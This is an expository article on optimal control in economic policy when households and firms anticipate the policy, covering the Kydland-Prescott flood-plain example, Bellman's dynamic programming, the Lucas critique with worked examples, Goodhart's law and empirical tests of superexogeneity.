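# Optimal control and policy design when the controlled agents anticipate the policy

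## What does optimal control assume about the thing it controls?

Optimal control is a branch of applied mathematics for finding the best way to steer a system over time. The system may be a rocket, a factory's stock of parts or, since the 1950s, a national economy. The method uses a description of how the system responds to each action to work out which actions best serve a stated goal. A rocket's response to thrust doesn't depend on what its operators plan to do next week, but people and firms often act on the policy they expect, so a change of policy can change their behaviour before it takes effect.

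*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates much of the difficulty with a short example. Suppose that society would be best off with no houses on a certain flood plain, but that once houses stand there, the sensible course is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the cost. If people knew that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will build them once there are houses to protect, so unless a law forbids it, they move in and the army's engineers build the levees.

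Suppose living on the flood plain is worth 30 to the households, a levee costs the government 40, and a flood would do damage of 100 to unprotected houses. Once the houses are there, the government compares 40 with 100 and builds the levee. The households foresee this and move in, so society spends 40 for a benefit of 30. If the government could not build the levee, the households would compare a gain of 30 with a loss of 100 and stay away, and nobody would lose anything. The loss occurs even though nobody miscalculates, because the government's decision is correct once the houses are there, and the households moved there because they predicted it.

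Evidence from real flood plains supports the example only in part. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimated that new levees in the United States raised the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. But those levees had already been built, and the example is about protection that people only expect. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) is more relevant because it models developers and residents deciding where to build while the government plans a sea wall. In the model, government intervention creates moral hazard (people take on more risk because someone else will bear part of the cost), which keeps people on the coast who would otherwise move inland, even over the long run. This incentive does not always lead to more building in risky places, however. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain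 development, new research shows* (2024) describes a national survey which found that between 2001 and 2019 the country built fewer structures on flood plains than random siting would have produced. Louisiana and Florida accounted for the vast majority of the flood-plain structures that were built.

### States, actions and rules

In control theory, the *controller* is whoever chooses the policy, such as a government, a central bank, a firm or an algorithm. The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system at a given moment, and an *action* is what the controller does at that moment. The *objective* is the quantity the controller tries to maximize, or minimize if it measures a loss. A *policy rule* is a function that assigns an action to every possible situation, not a single action or a fixed schedule of actions.

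Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, explained why it is better to look for a rule than a timetable. With ten possible actions at each of 30 stages, there are 10^30 timetables, far too many to compare. But someone steering a system only needs to know what to do now, given its current state. If the system has 100 possible states, finding the best action for each state at each stage takes about 30,000 comparisons.

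What makes this shortcut legitimate is Bellman's *principle of optimality*: however the system reached its present state, the rest of an optimal policy must itself be optimal from that state onward. The controller can therefore work backwards from the end. In Bellman's notation, for a system without chance,

f_N(p) = max over k of f_(N−1)(T_k(p)).

Here p is the current state, T_k(p) is the state to which action k leads, and f_N(p) is the best result obtainable with N stages left. The future enters the calculation only through the next state. As the economist de Zeeuw (2024) explains in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, a controller who recalculates halfway through therefore has no reason to change the plan.

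One equation is enough to see the method at work. It is a special case of the model through which Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, retell the history of control in economics. Let x be the gap between some quantity, say inflation, and its target, and let u be the controller's action:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + e(t).

The last term is a random shock with mean zero and variance σ², independent from one period to the next. If the controller does nothing, nine tenths of any gap carries over to the next period and a new shock is added. The gap's long-run variance v therefore satisfies v = 0.81v + σ², which gives v = σ²/0.19, or about 5.26σ².

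Suppose the controller wants to keep the average squared gap as small as possible, with no penalty for acting. With one period to go, the expected loss is (0.9x + u)² + σ². The best action is u = −0.9x, which cancels everything that would have carried over and leaves a loss of σ² whatever x was. With two periods to go, the problem is the same except for an added constant, so the best action is the same. This reasoning applies to every earlier period too, so the best rule is u = −0.9x at every date. Under this rule, the gap equals the latest shock, and its long-run variance falls from 5.26σ² to σ².

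If the objective also penalizes effort, the best rule responds less strongly to x. With equal weights on u² and x², it is roughly u = −0.54x, which leaves a variance of 1.15σ². This keeps most of the benefit with little more than half the effort. With or without the penalty, the best rule does not depend on the size of the shocks, so the controller can compute it as if there were no noise. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved this property, called *certainty equivalence*, in the 1950s for linear systems with quadratic losses.

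### From engineering to economic policy

Economists took up these tools almost as soon as engineers had them. According to Neck's *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy*, Arnold Tustin was the first control engineer to analyse economic policy, in 1953. He drew economies as block diagrams, the way an electrical engineer draws a circuit. A. W. Phillips, another engineer, had by then joined the London School of Economics, where in 1949 he built a computer that represented national income as water flowing through connected tubes. In 1954 he tested feedback rules for stabilising an economic model and found that some intuitively sensible ones made the model swing more.

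Phillips and Tustin asked whether a policy would keep the economy stable, and the next question was which policy was best. In the mid-1950s Simon, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, computed optimal linear rules for a firm's production, inventories and workforce. Holt applied the approach to fiscal and monetary policy in 1962. Rudolf Kalman, an electrical engineer, had published the key paper on solving linear-quadratic problems in 1960. Neck reports that from September 1972, staff at the Federal Reserve Board used such methods to prepare recommendations on the trade-off between unemployment and inflation.

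Kendrick (1976), in *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*, counted about 60 applications to some 39 economic models over twenty years, the largest with more than 300 equations. Engineers and economists had been asking whether methods that guide aircraft and spacecraft could also control inflation and unemployment, and his answer was cautious. For the Eisenhower years, the calculated policies looked substantially better than what had happened. For the Kennedy years, they mostly lowered unemployment by raising inflation, and this trade-off was only slightly better than the one the economy already offered. He also listed an open problem from an early version of Kydland and Prescott's work: merely announcing a feedback policy might change how people behave, and so make the policy perform worse than calculated.

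### What the equation leaves out

In the example above, next period's gap depends on today's gap, today's action and chance. Nothing in it depends on what the controller will do the period after. Kydland and Prescott identified this as the condition for using optimal control at all: outcomes and the movement of the state may depend on the current state and on current and past policy, but not on expected future policy. Written out, the method assumes

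x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e(t)),

whereas on the flood plain the number of houses next year depends also on the levees that people expect the year after.

The assumption can hold even when the system includes people. If everyone forecast inflation mechanically, for instance by averaging the past few years, expected inflation would be one more state variable, and the controller could steer it like any other. Kydland and Prescott conceded this, but objected that electing a government with different priorities changes forecasts at once, before the government has done anything that would affect an average of past years.

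Backward reasoning can still work when there is an opponent. It solves one of Bellman's own examples, a game in which two players try to ruin each other. In that game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and neither gains by fixing its strategy first. Problems arise when the two sides' interests partly overlap, as a government's and its citizens' do, and a promise about the future could leave both sides better off.

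A controlled party of this kind is a *strategic agent*, which has its own goals and chooses its actions based on the policy it expects. Its *best response* is the action that best serves those goals, given what it expects the others to do. Economists usually also assume *rational expectations*, meaning that agents' forecasts are correct on average, given what they know, including how the controller chooses policy. Agents can meet this assumption without perfect foresight. For example, households need to know that the government tends to build levees where there are houses, but not when it will build one or how high it will be. Kydland and Prescott thought the standard calculation fails even if agents can only partly predict policy, though they acknowledged that economists still disputed whether real forecasts are rational.

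Once the agents look ahead, the controller is playing a game with them. In a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. The government is the natural leader, and households and firms are the followers. *Commitment* means choosing a plan or rule in advance and being unable to abandon it later. *Discretion* means choosing the best action at each date given the situation at the time. On the flood plain, commitment would be a ban on levees that no later government could lift, whereas a government with discretion builds the levee.

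A single controller steering a passive system without uncertainty gets the same result whether it fixes all its actions at the outset or chooses each one after seeing the current state. In a game the results can differ, as de Zeeuw shows with a two-stage example in which each of two players tries to minimise its own costs. If both players choose afresh after seeing the outcome of the first stage, each ends up with total costs of 4. If both fix their actions for both stages at the outset, their costs are 3 and 2. The difference arises because, when the second player will adapt to whatever state arises, the first player gains by steering toward a state in which that adaptation favours it. It no longer gains from doing so once the second player's later action is fixed.

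### Three ways the assumption can fail

The mildest-looking failure is a forecasting error, in which the response that the controller estimated changes when the rule changes. Robert Lucas made this argument famous in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. Following Chatelain and Ralf, we can split the coefficient 0.9 in the one-equation model into a mechanical part, say 0.5, and a part that comes from the private sector's own reactions, say 0.4. If firms stop reacting once they see that the controller offsets every gap, the true coefficient becomes 0.5, the rule u = −0.9x overcorrects, and the variance is 1.19σ² instead of the σ² the controller expected. That loss is small, but if the firms' reactions had shifted so far that the coefficient fell to −0.1, the same rule would have let the variance grow without limit. A controller cannot determine from the algebra alone which of these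 cases it is in.

Even if the government on the flood plain can predict exactly how households will respond, it will want to drop today's best plan, "no levees, whatever happens", as soon as houses stand there. This is *time inconsistency*, in which the best plan stops being best when its later steps fall due, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Patents have the same structure. Before an invention exists, society wants to promise the inventor a monopoly, but afterwards it would do better to let everyone copy the invention.

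Kydland and Prescott set out to show that control methods worked with rational expectations, and at first they thought this problem was minor. They eventually concluded that there was no way to apply control theory to economic planning under rational expectations. Chatelain and Ralf think this conclusion was overstated and helped keep useful tools out of macroeconomics for almost two decades. Neck thinks the way forward is dynamic game theory, which grew out of control theory.

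Agents can also distort the data from which the controller learns. Control theory has long allowed for measurement error, but in Kendrick's general model, the error is random noise in the controller's reading of the state. Strategic agents who know how the controller will use the reading have a reason to influence it. If the army's engineers ranked flood plains for protection by the property values that owners report, owners would report high values. Similarly, if a lender's algorithm has learned that people with several bank accounts tend to repay, applicants who find this out can open more accounts without becoming any more likely to repay. Averaging over more observations reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove these errors if the data are gathered under the same rule, because they all lean the same way.

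## Why do estimated responses change when the policy changes?

Any estimate of how people respond to policy comes from a period when some policy rule was already in force, so it reflects both people's preferences and what they expected the controller to do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas used this fact to criticize how economists were using statistical models to advise governments, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Those models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that the models could not support such a conclusion, however well they fitted the past.

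### The argument

Lucas wrote the standard model of the time as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy together with other outside influences, and ε is a random shock. An economist chooses the form of F in advance, then uses past data to estimate θ, a list of numbers that might include the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate two policies, the economist puts a different future path of x into the equation for each, keeps θ the same, and compares the resulting paths of y.

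F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which cannot decide how much to save or invest without some view of the future. Lucas pointed out that "find the best plan when future prices might follow any path at all" is not a well-defined problem. Every number in θ therefore depends on expectations, many of them about policy. An economist who changes the policy but keeps θ fixed is assuming that people still expect the old one.

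Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, set out a version small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that people's behaviour y depends on the policy they expect next period, with strength γ, and that the controller's rule carries a fraction λ of today's policy over to the next period:

y(t+1) = γ × (expected x(t+1)) + noise,
x(t+1) = λx(t) + noise.

People who know the rule expect λx(t), so the data follow y(t+1) = θx(t) + noise, with θ = γλ. If γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, an economist will estimate θ as 0.4. If the controller then switches to short-lived interventions, with λ = 0.2, the true θ falls to 0.1, and policy has a quarter of the estimated effect.

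Economists call the equation with θ in it a *reduced-form relation*, a statistical regularity that holds under one policy and may change with the policy. A *structural parameter*, such as γ here, is supposed to stay fixed when the policy changes. If the controller knew γ, it could work out a *policy counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened under a different rule. In this simple model, it could recover γ from the old data by observing θ and λ and dividing one by the other. But this gives the correct γ only if the economist is right about how expectations enter the first equation, and a mistake about that would not show up in the fit of the reduced form.

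### Why good forecasts prove little

By the 1970s, the large models forecast the next few quarters well, and Lucas did not dispute this. Within the standard theory, this was a good reason to trust their policy simulations too. If θ is fixed and the shocks are small, the same estimate of θ that produces accurate short-term forecasts also produces accurate long-term simulations.

Lucas replied that forecasters did not behave as if they believed θ was fixed. They rarely used the data available for 1929 to 1946, although more observations should have sharpened their estimates if θ were fixed. They re-estimated their equations often. When a model's predictions had been too high for several quarters in a row, they lowered its intercept by the average error, and their forecasts improved. These habits make sense if θ drifts. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had formalised the idea by letting θ follow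 a random walk, in which each period's value equals the last one plus a random step. Because θ moves little in one quarter, a forecaster who relies on recent data can predict the next quarter well. But the typical drift over a hundred quarters is ten times the quarterly one, and it keeps growing without limit, so the same forecaster may know almost nothing about the long run.

The two-equation example shows the same problem without any drift. As long as λ stays at 0.8, no estimate predicts better than θ = 0.4, but even a century of successful forecasts would not show what happens when λ is 0.2.

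Lucas also rejected some economists' hope that θ would change slowly enough for simulations to be roughly right for the first few quarters after a change of policy. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households that know it is temporary hardly cut their spending, so the share of after-tax income that they spend jumps at once. Even where people adjust slowly, the later harm still matters. The Phillips curves of the day roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of that time, but not the worse trade-off between inflation and unemployment that followed.

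### A permanent supplement to income

Lucas's first worked example starts from Milton Friedman's theory that households spend a fraction k of their *permanent income*, the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the income they actually expect. John Muth had shown how they should form that expectation when income contains both passing fluctuations and lasting changes. The best forecast is an average of past incomes in which each year counts for a fraction m of the year after it. Putting the forecast into the theory, with β as the factor by which households discount next year's income, gives

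c(t) = k(1−β)y(t) + kβ(1−m)[y(t) + m·y(t−1) + m²·y(t−2) + …] + noise.

This equation will fit decades of consumption data very well, even if an economist finds it by trial and error.

Suppose the government now gives a household an extra 100 a year forever, and the household knows it. Permanent income rises by 100 immediately, and with k = 0.9 consumption rises by 90. The estimated equation treats the first payment like any other rise in income, and in the past much of each rise soon disappeared. With β = 0.95 and m = 0.6, it predicts that consumption will be about 39 higher in the first year, 59 higher in the second and 72 higher in the third.

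That error eventually dies out, but if the supplement grows by 2% a year, the predicted effect settles at about 60% of the true one. If the government instead hands out random supplements that average zero, the old equation still predicts average consumption correctly but gets its variability wrong, because a year's income has become a poorer guide to future income and households give it less weight. If these payments double the variance of the temporary part of income, the weight on the latest year in the household's forecast falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

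These calculations all assume that the household understands the policy. Lucas saw no reason to think the old equation would do any better for policies that deliberately fool people. This seems slightly too strong, since a household that mistakes the supplement for ordinary income will at first respond as the equation predicts. To rely on the equation, though, the forecaster would still have to know that the household was making that mistake and how long it would continue to do so.

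### A tax credit that comes and goes

An investment tax credit lets a firm recover part of the price of new equipment through its tax bill. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published estimates of how much such measures stimulate investment. Lucas regarded their work as the best of its kind, but they had implicitly assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. A credit intended to fight recessions is meant to be temporary, so that firms will buy equipment sooner, while the credit lasts.

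Lucas took an interest rate of 14% a year and a depreciation rate of 15% from Hall and Jorgenson. At those rates and without any credit, a firm that buys a machine for 100 and sells it a year later pays 114 including interest and gets back 85, so a year's use costs 29. A permanent credit of 10% lowers the purchase price to 90, but it also lowers the resale price by 10%, because next year's buyers can claim the credit on a new machine. The cost of a year's use falls only to 26.1. If the credit will be gone next year, the firm still buys at 90 but sells at 85, so a year's use costs 17.6.

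Lucas let the credit switch on and off at random. Let q be the probability that a credit that is off today will be on next year, and p the probability that a credit that is on today will still be on next year. With r for interest, δ for depreciation and Ψ for the size of the credit, switching it on raises the capital stock that firms want by

K × Ψ × [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)],

where K collects things that do not depend on expectations, such as the tax rate on profits. Applied to the machine, the formula gives these results:

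| What firms expect | Year's use, credit off | Year's use, 10% credit on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never granted, but permanent once granted (q = 0, p = 1) | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| On every other year (q = 1, p = 0) | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

Hall and Jorgenson's method corresponds to the top row. In the extreme case at the bottom, the true effect is (2 + r − δ)/(r + δ) times as large, or about 7 times. In the more realistic middle case, it is about 4.5 times as large.

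These ratios come from a model in which firms adjust their capital fully within a year. Lucas expected slower adjustment to bring the figure of 4.5 down somewhat, though he still thought the true effect might well be several times the estimate. The ratios also compare years with and without the credit inside the same on-and-off regime, so they don't measure the effect of introducing that regime. As the middle row shows, a year's use of a machine costs 30.7 when the credit is off, compared with 29 when there is never a credit, because a firm that buys now risks seeing its machine lose value when the credit returns. Averaged over the whole cycle, the cost is about 28.5, hardly less than with no credit at all. The policy mainly moves investment from one year to another, which is what a measure against recessions should do, and the assumption of permanence hides this effect.

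### Inflation and output

The third example concerns the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Lucas worked with output instead of unemployment. In his model, a producer sees the price of her own product before she knows other prices. She should produce more if only her price has risen, but she gains nothing from producing more if all prices have risen together. She can't tell the two cases apart, so she has to judge from experience.

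Let τ² be the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² the variance of the general level around what people expected. Her best guess attributes a share s = τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any price surprise to her own market. Adding up over all producers gives

output above normal = h × s × (inflation − expected inflation),

where h measures how strongly producers respond to a price that they believe to be relatively high.

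If h = 1, τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, then s is 0.8. When inflation averages 2%, an economist will find that each extra point of inflation goes with 0.8% more output, and will conclude that 5% inflation would raise output by 2.4%. Once the government delivers 5% every year, producers expect it, and output returns to normal. The government might try to keep surprising them by making inflation erratic. But if this raises σ² from 1 to 16, s falls to 0.2, and each point of surprise inflation raises output only a quarter as much as before.

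The same model shows why the tests then in use could not determine whether higher inflation had a lasting effect. Economists added up the estimated coefficients on present and past inflation. If half of any movement in inflation normally carries over into the next year, the coefficients will be 0.8 and −0.4. Their sum suggests a lasting gain of 0.4% for each point of inflation, but the true lasting gain is zero. The −0.4 depends on how inflation used to behave, and a new policy would change that.

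Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objects that the model is very narrow. It has a single good, and output can depart from normal only because producers misjudge the general price level. He argues that a result that holds in one specially built example may fail in others. This is a fair objection to treating the example as proof that steady inflation never affects output. It is weaker against the claim that the slope depends on policy, because one reasonable example is enough to show that economists can't assume a stable slope. On the separate question of whether governments ever tried to exploit the curve, David Laidler, in the roundtable *Monetary non-neutrality and stabilisation policies 50 years after Lucas’s “expectations” paper* (Blanchard, Cherrier and colleagues, 2022), called it a myth that the trade-off had guided policy in the 1960s and 1970s.

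### Earlier versions and Goodhart's law

Lucas wrote that almost everything in his essay was implicit in Friedman, Muth and, earlier, Frank Knight, and that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, two founders of econometrics, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Knight and Muth supplied the central idea, that economists can predict people's responses only when both sides have the same view of what people are trying to forecast. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) adds Ragnar Frisch, who had raised much the same problem under the name "autonomy" when he criticised Tinbergen's early models.

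Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, came to a similar conclusion from experience. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had been most stably related to national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and those for the measures the banks had picked seemed to have broken down the most. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. This became known as *Goodhart's law*.

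In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The observation was also hard to interpret, because the oil shock of 1973–74 and a boom and bust in property, both of which he mentions, would have disturbed the relationships anyway. Even if nobody reacts to the policy, a relationship chosen because it looked the most stable of several will tend to look less stable later, since it stood out partly by chance.

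Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument and is somewhat more general, because officials who have announced a target may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by others, so that they can report success. The law also covers cases in which expectations play no part. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart’s Law?*, imagines a government that notices that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and restricts the sale of rings to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway. The policy fails without any change in expectations, because rings never caused births. In Lucas's examples, income does cause consumption and the credit does cause investment, but the size of the effect depends on the policy rule. Steele finds Lucas's narrower version less pessimistic, since it suggests what an economist would have to know to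 get the answer right.

### What Lucas thought economists could still do

Lucas proposed to stop treating policy as an arbitrary list of future actions and to describe it as a rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)),
y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

The numbers in λ describe the rule, and η stands for random departures from it. A change of policy is now a change in λ. It alters what the controller does in each situation, and it also alters θ, because people revise their own decision rules. The economist's task is to estimate how θ depends on λ. In Marcellino and Salmon's example, θ was γλ.

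How well an economist can predict people's responses to a new policy depends on how the change is made. If a government changes course through a series of decisions that follow no pattern it has discussed or announced, people will learn about the new policy only gradually and may at first take it for noise, so nobody can say in advance how they will respond. If the government instead adopts a rule after open discussion and people understand it, they and the economist are forecasting the same thing, and the economist has some hope of predicting their response. Lucas was confident that good estimates were possible for measures against recessions that are built into the tax system in a stable and well-understood way, but not for ad hoc measures. To predict the effect of the investment tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962, an economist would have to work out what rule firms thought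 the government was following. That may be impossible, because the credit was new and firms had no record to go on.

This argument is about what economists can know, and it doesn't imply that rules produce better results. Lucas accepted that a person or committee acting with discretion might do better than any rule, but he argued that nobody could establish this from data. The argument also requires people to have "understood" the rule, which takes more than knowing what the law says. The next legislature can repeal a credit, and a firm deciding whether to buy a machine will consider how likely that is. The λ that matters is therefore the rule people believe in, which may differ from the one written in law.

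### Impossible or only difficult?

Chatelain and Ralf, whose one-equation model appeared earlier, think that Lucas took a hard statistical problem and declared it insoluble. The problem is one of *identification*, which means working out separate causes from data in which they always occur together. Write the model as

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + e(t), with u(t) = −f·x(t).

An observer of this system sees only the fraction of each gap that carries over to the next period, a − bf. Suppose that the controller has always used f = 0.5 and that the fraction is 0.4. This could mean that a = 0.9 and b = 1, so policy has a strong effect, or that a = 0.4 and b = 0, so it has none. If the controller raises f to 0.9, the carry-over falls to zero in the first case and stays at 0.4 in the second. For the same reason, a reduced-form relation can look stable even when a and f change. With b = 1, if a rises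 to 1.2 just as the controller raises f to 0.8, the carry-over is still 0.4.

Economists had met this problem before in markets, where prices and quantities reflect supply and demand together. In 1950 Tjalling Koopmans described how to separate the two using an outside influence that affects only one of them. In the policy problem, such an influence would be a movement in u that isn't a response to x, which is hard to find. When statisticians estimated the effects of interest rates in the 1980s and after, they often found that inflation rose after the central bank raised rates, a result known as the "price puzzle". Central banks raise rates when inflation is rising, so the two tend to move together even if higher rates reduce inflation. A central bank that acted on this estimate would cut rates when inflation rose, which would make inflation more persistent.

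Chatelain and Ralf are right that this kind of difficulty is a reason to look for better evidence, not to give up on it. Lucas invites their complaint in some places, for instance when he claims that simulations with the existing models could in principle give no useful information about alternative policies. But they misread the passage they rely on most. They quote Lucas as saying that a certain possibility could not be established empirically, and they insert in brackets that he means feedback rules. The possibility he describes is that officials with a free hand might outperform any rule. His own G is a feedback rule, since it makes policy depend on the state of the economy, and such rules are the ones whose effects he thought economists could assess.

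Their remedy also covers only part of Lucas's problem. Random movements in u can reveal a and b under the present rule, but not whether a and b would stay the same under another rule, which was the question in all three of his examples. A firm's response to one surprise tax credit is little help in predicting its response to a credit that it expects every sixth year.

Chatelain and Ralf have a better case on the history. They quote the economist Alan Blinder, who complained in 1982 that screaming "Lucas critique!" was enough to end a conversation. Olivier Blanchard, at the roundtable, also thought economists had oversold the critique, because many of the relations they work with are fairly stable.

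Many economists concluded that they should build their models from the choices of individual households and firms, whose tastes and technology would presumably stay the same whatever the government did. According to Chatelain and Ralf, this shifts the identification problem to individual behavior without solving it. A household that saves more when its wealth is low is itself following a feedback rule, and the data again mix that rule with the process it regulates. Glasner (2015) likewise argues in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* that the new models are no less vulnerable than those they replaced.

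One of Lucas's own later calculations illustrates the danger. In 1987 he estimated that Americans would pay about $8.50 per person a year, at 1983 prices, to be rid of the ups and downs in consumption since the Second World War, and he concluded that such instability was a minor problem. The calculation uses the variance of consumption after the war, when governments were trying to stabilise the economy. Before the war the standard deviation was about three times as large, which makes the estimated cost about nine times as large. If stabilisation policy accounts for part of the difference, the low post-war figure is a reduced-form result and can't show that the policy was unnecessary. The comparison doesn't prove that the policy worked either, since bank regulation and fast growth probably helped too. Models built on individual choice thus face a similar, though perhaps smaller, problem.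 People's patience plausibly changes less with the tax code than their investment plans do, but a modeller has to show this.

Marcellino and Salmon argue that if people are as rational as Lucas supposes, they know that governments change their policies and will have allowed for this when they chose their decision rules. A new policy is then one of the possibilities they had already considered, so θ need not change. They may also have chosen a *robust* rule, one that performs acceptably across a range of policies instead of perfectly under one. Such a rule can stay fixed as long as policy stays within that range, but Marcellino and Salmon accept that Lucas's critique applies again once policy leaves it. A controller can use this limit on the critique only if it has some idea of which policies people have prepared for.

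### Which questions have answers

The tax credit is a convenient example for sorting the questions a controller might ask, because its formula separates firms' expectations from everything else.

Economists can use old data to predict the effects of actions taken under an unchanged rule without a theory of expectations. If the credit has come and gone for many years under the same rule, they can compare the years with and without it to get the middle row of the table directly. The estimate will still be good the next time the credit comes on under that rule, because it already includes the effect of firms' expectations.

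If the government wants to change the rule, say from one year in six to one year in three, the same comparison gives the wrong answer. The economist needs to know how the response varies with p and q, and can estimate this from places and periods that had different rules or derive it from a model like Lucas's in which r and δ are known. Both methods work only if firms understand the new rule.

For a one-off credit that nobody has explained, p and q are whatever firms happen to believe, so no single estimate is defensible. But both are probabilities, so q − p must lie between −1 and 1, and the bracket in the formula must lie between 0.29 and 1.99. If the rest of the model is right, the credit raises investment while it lasts by between one and about seven times the amount that Hall and Jorgenson's method predicts. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but a government worried about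 overheating the economy can conclude from it that the standard estimate is likely to be too low.

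## How large is the effect in real economies?

Lucas's figures for how wrong an estimate could be came from models, not from observed changes of policy. In 1979 he and Thomas Sargent accepted that it is an empirical question whether a particular model still works after a change of policy. Economists usually look for a date when the controller changed its policy rule, then check whether equations estimated on earlier data still hold afterwards. Many have used October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, tightened monetary policy and began to announce targets for the money supply.

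### Keynesian tests of the Phillips curve

Blinder published the first such check by a Keynesian economist in 1979, as Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues recount in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*. He predicted inflation from unemployment and past inflation, using the weights on past inflation to represent people's expectations. If people had started to forecast inflation differently, those weights should have changed. In a 1988 version with data from 1955 to 1987, he found no statistically significant change.

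Blanchard (1984) took the Phillips curve from a commercial forecasting model and re-estimated it, adding the years after 1978 one at a time. Its coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. But an equation linking long-term interest rates to short-term ones shifted when he re-estimated it the same way. This difference makes sense because a long-term rate depends directly on the short-term rates that bond traders expect the central bank to set, and traders who misjudge the central bank lose money quickly.

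Robert Gordon and Stephen King (1982) first checked that policy had changed. Using data from 1954 to 1980, they found a break in money supply growth in early 1967 but none in their inflation equation. They estimated that lowering inflation by one percentage point would mean losing 4.3% of a year's output. Other economists later found that the output lost during Volcker's disinflation was about what estimates from the late 1970s implied. If workers and firms had understood and believed the new policy, inflation could have fallen with much less lost output.

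Bennett McCallum replied that people may not have believed the central bank, in which case the high cost was no evidence against Lucas. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that in practice the old equations gave roughly the right answer for a central bank that people didn't yet believe.

The Keynesians also disputed that the breakdown of the Phillips curve in the 1970s supported Lucas. Otto Eckstein used a large model to simulate seven possible causes, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy, and only an energy crisis reproduced the observed combination of high inflation and high unemployment. The curve could therefore have broken down because it omitted oil prices, even if nobody had anticipated policy.

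### Superexogeneity

Robert Engle and David Hendry proposed a more formal test, of a property called *superexogeneity*. It uses one equation for people's behaviour given a policy variable, such as how much money they hold at a given interest rate, and another for how the policy variable itself moves. The economist finds dates when the policy equation changed and tests whether the behavioural equation changed too. If it stayed the same, the interest rate is superexogenous for money demand, and the economist can keep using the equation when policy changes. (The full definition also requires that the behavioural equation can be estimated without modelling the policy process.)

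In Marcellino and Salmon's example, changing the policy rule cuts the estimated effect of policy from 0.4 to 0.1, so superexogeneity fails. If people instead reacted to current policy out of habit, the effect would stay at 0.4 and superexogeneity would hold.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's essay, which came to 513 citations between 1976 and 1990. They sorted the articles by whether they were theoretical or empirical, and by whether they examined the critique, mentioned it in passing or assumed it was right. They found almost no evidence for the critique and cited many tests, including their own on British money demand, in which the behavioural equation stayed stable.

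That count shows how readily economists had accepted the critique without testing it. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, since the stable results are informative only if the tests would have detected a change.

More recent data gave a different result. Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020), in *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested along the global financial crisis*, tested American money demand from 1990 to 2015 and rejected superexogeneity. Late in this period, the Federal Reserve bought so many bonds that its assets grew from about $900 billion to $4.5 trillion. But a financial panic also makes people want to hold more money, whatever they expect the central bank to do, so the crisis may explain the change in behaviour as much as the new policy does.

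### Small effects or weak tests?

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real change. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, measured the power of the superexogeneity test using artificial data from a model in which people anticipate policy. According to Mollick's encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique*, one monetary regime governs the first half of the sample, another unexpectedly replaces it, and the economist tests whether money demand and consumption have changed. The policy change had sizeable effects in the model, but the test usually failed to detect them in samples of realistic length.

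Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's model fitted real economies poorly. He ran a similar experiment using a model estimated on American data and policy rules that other economists had estimated for the periods before and after about 1980. In each of 5,000 runs, he generated 120 quarters of data under an early rule and 120 under a later one, assuming that people recognised the new rule at once and believed it would last. He then fitted equations that contained only past values, the kind Lucas had warned against, and tested them for a break.

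When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still detects a change in 5% of cases. Across Rudebusch's forward-looking models, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%. He argued that these rates were low mainly because the equations had barely changed. In his estimates, a rise of one percentage point in the real interest rate lowers output by only about 0.09% in the next quarter, so even a large change in how the central bank sets rates gives people little reason to revise their plans. When he raised that effect to 0.2%, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

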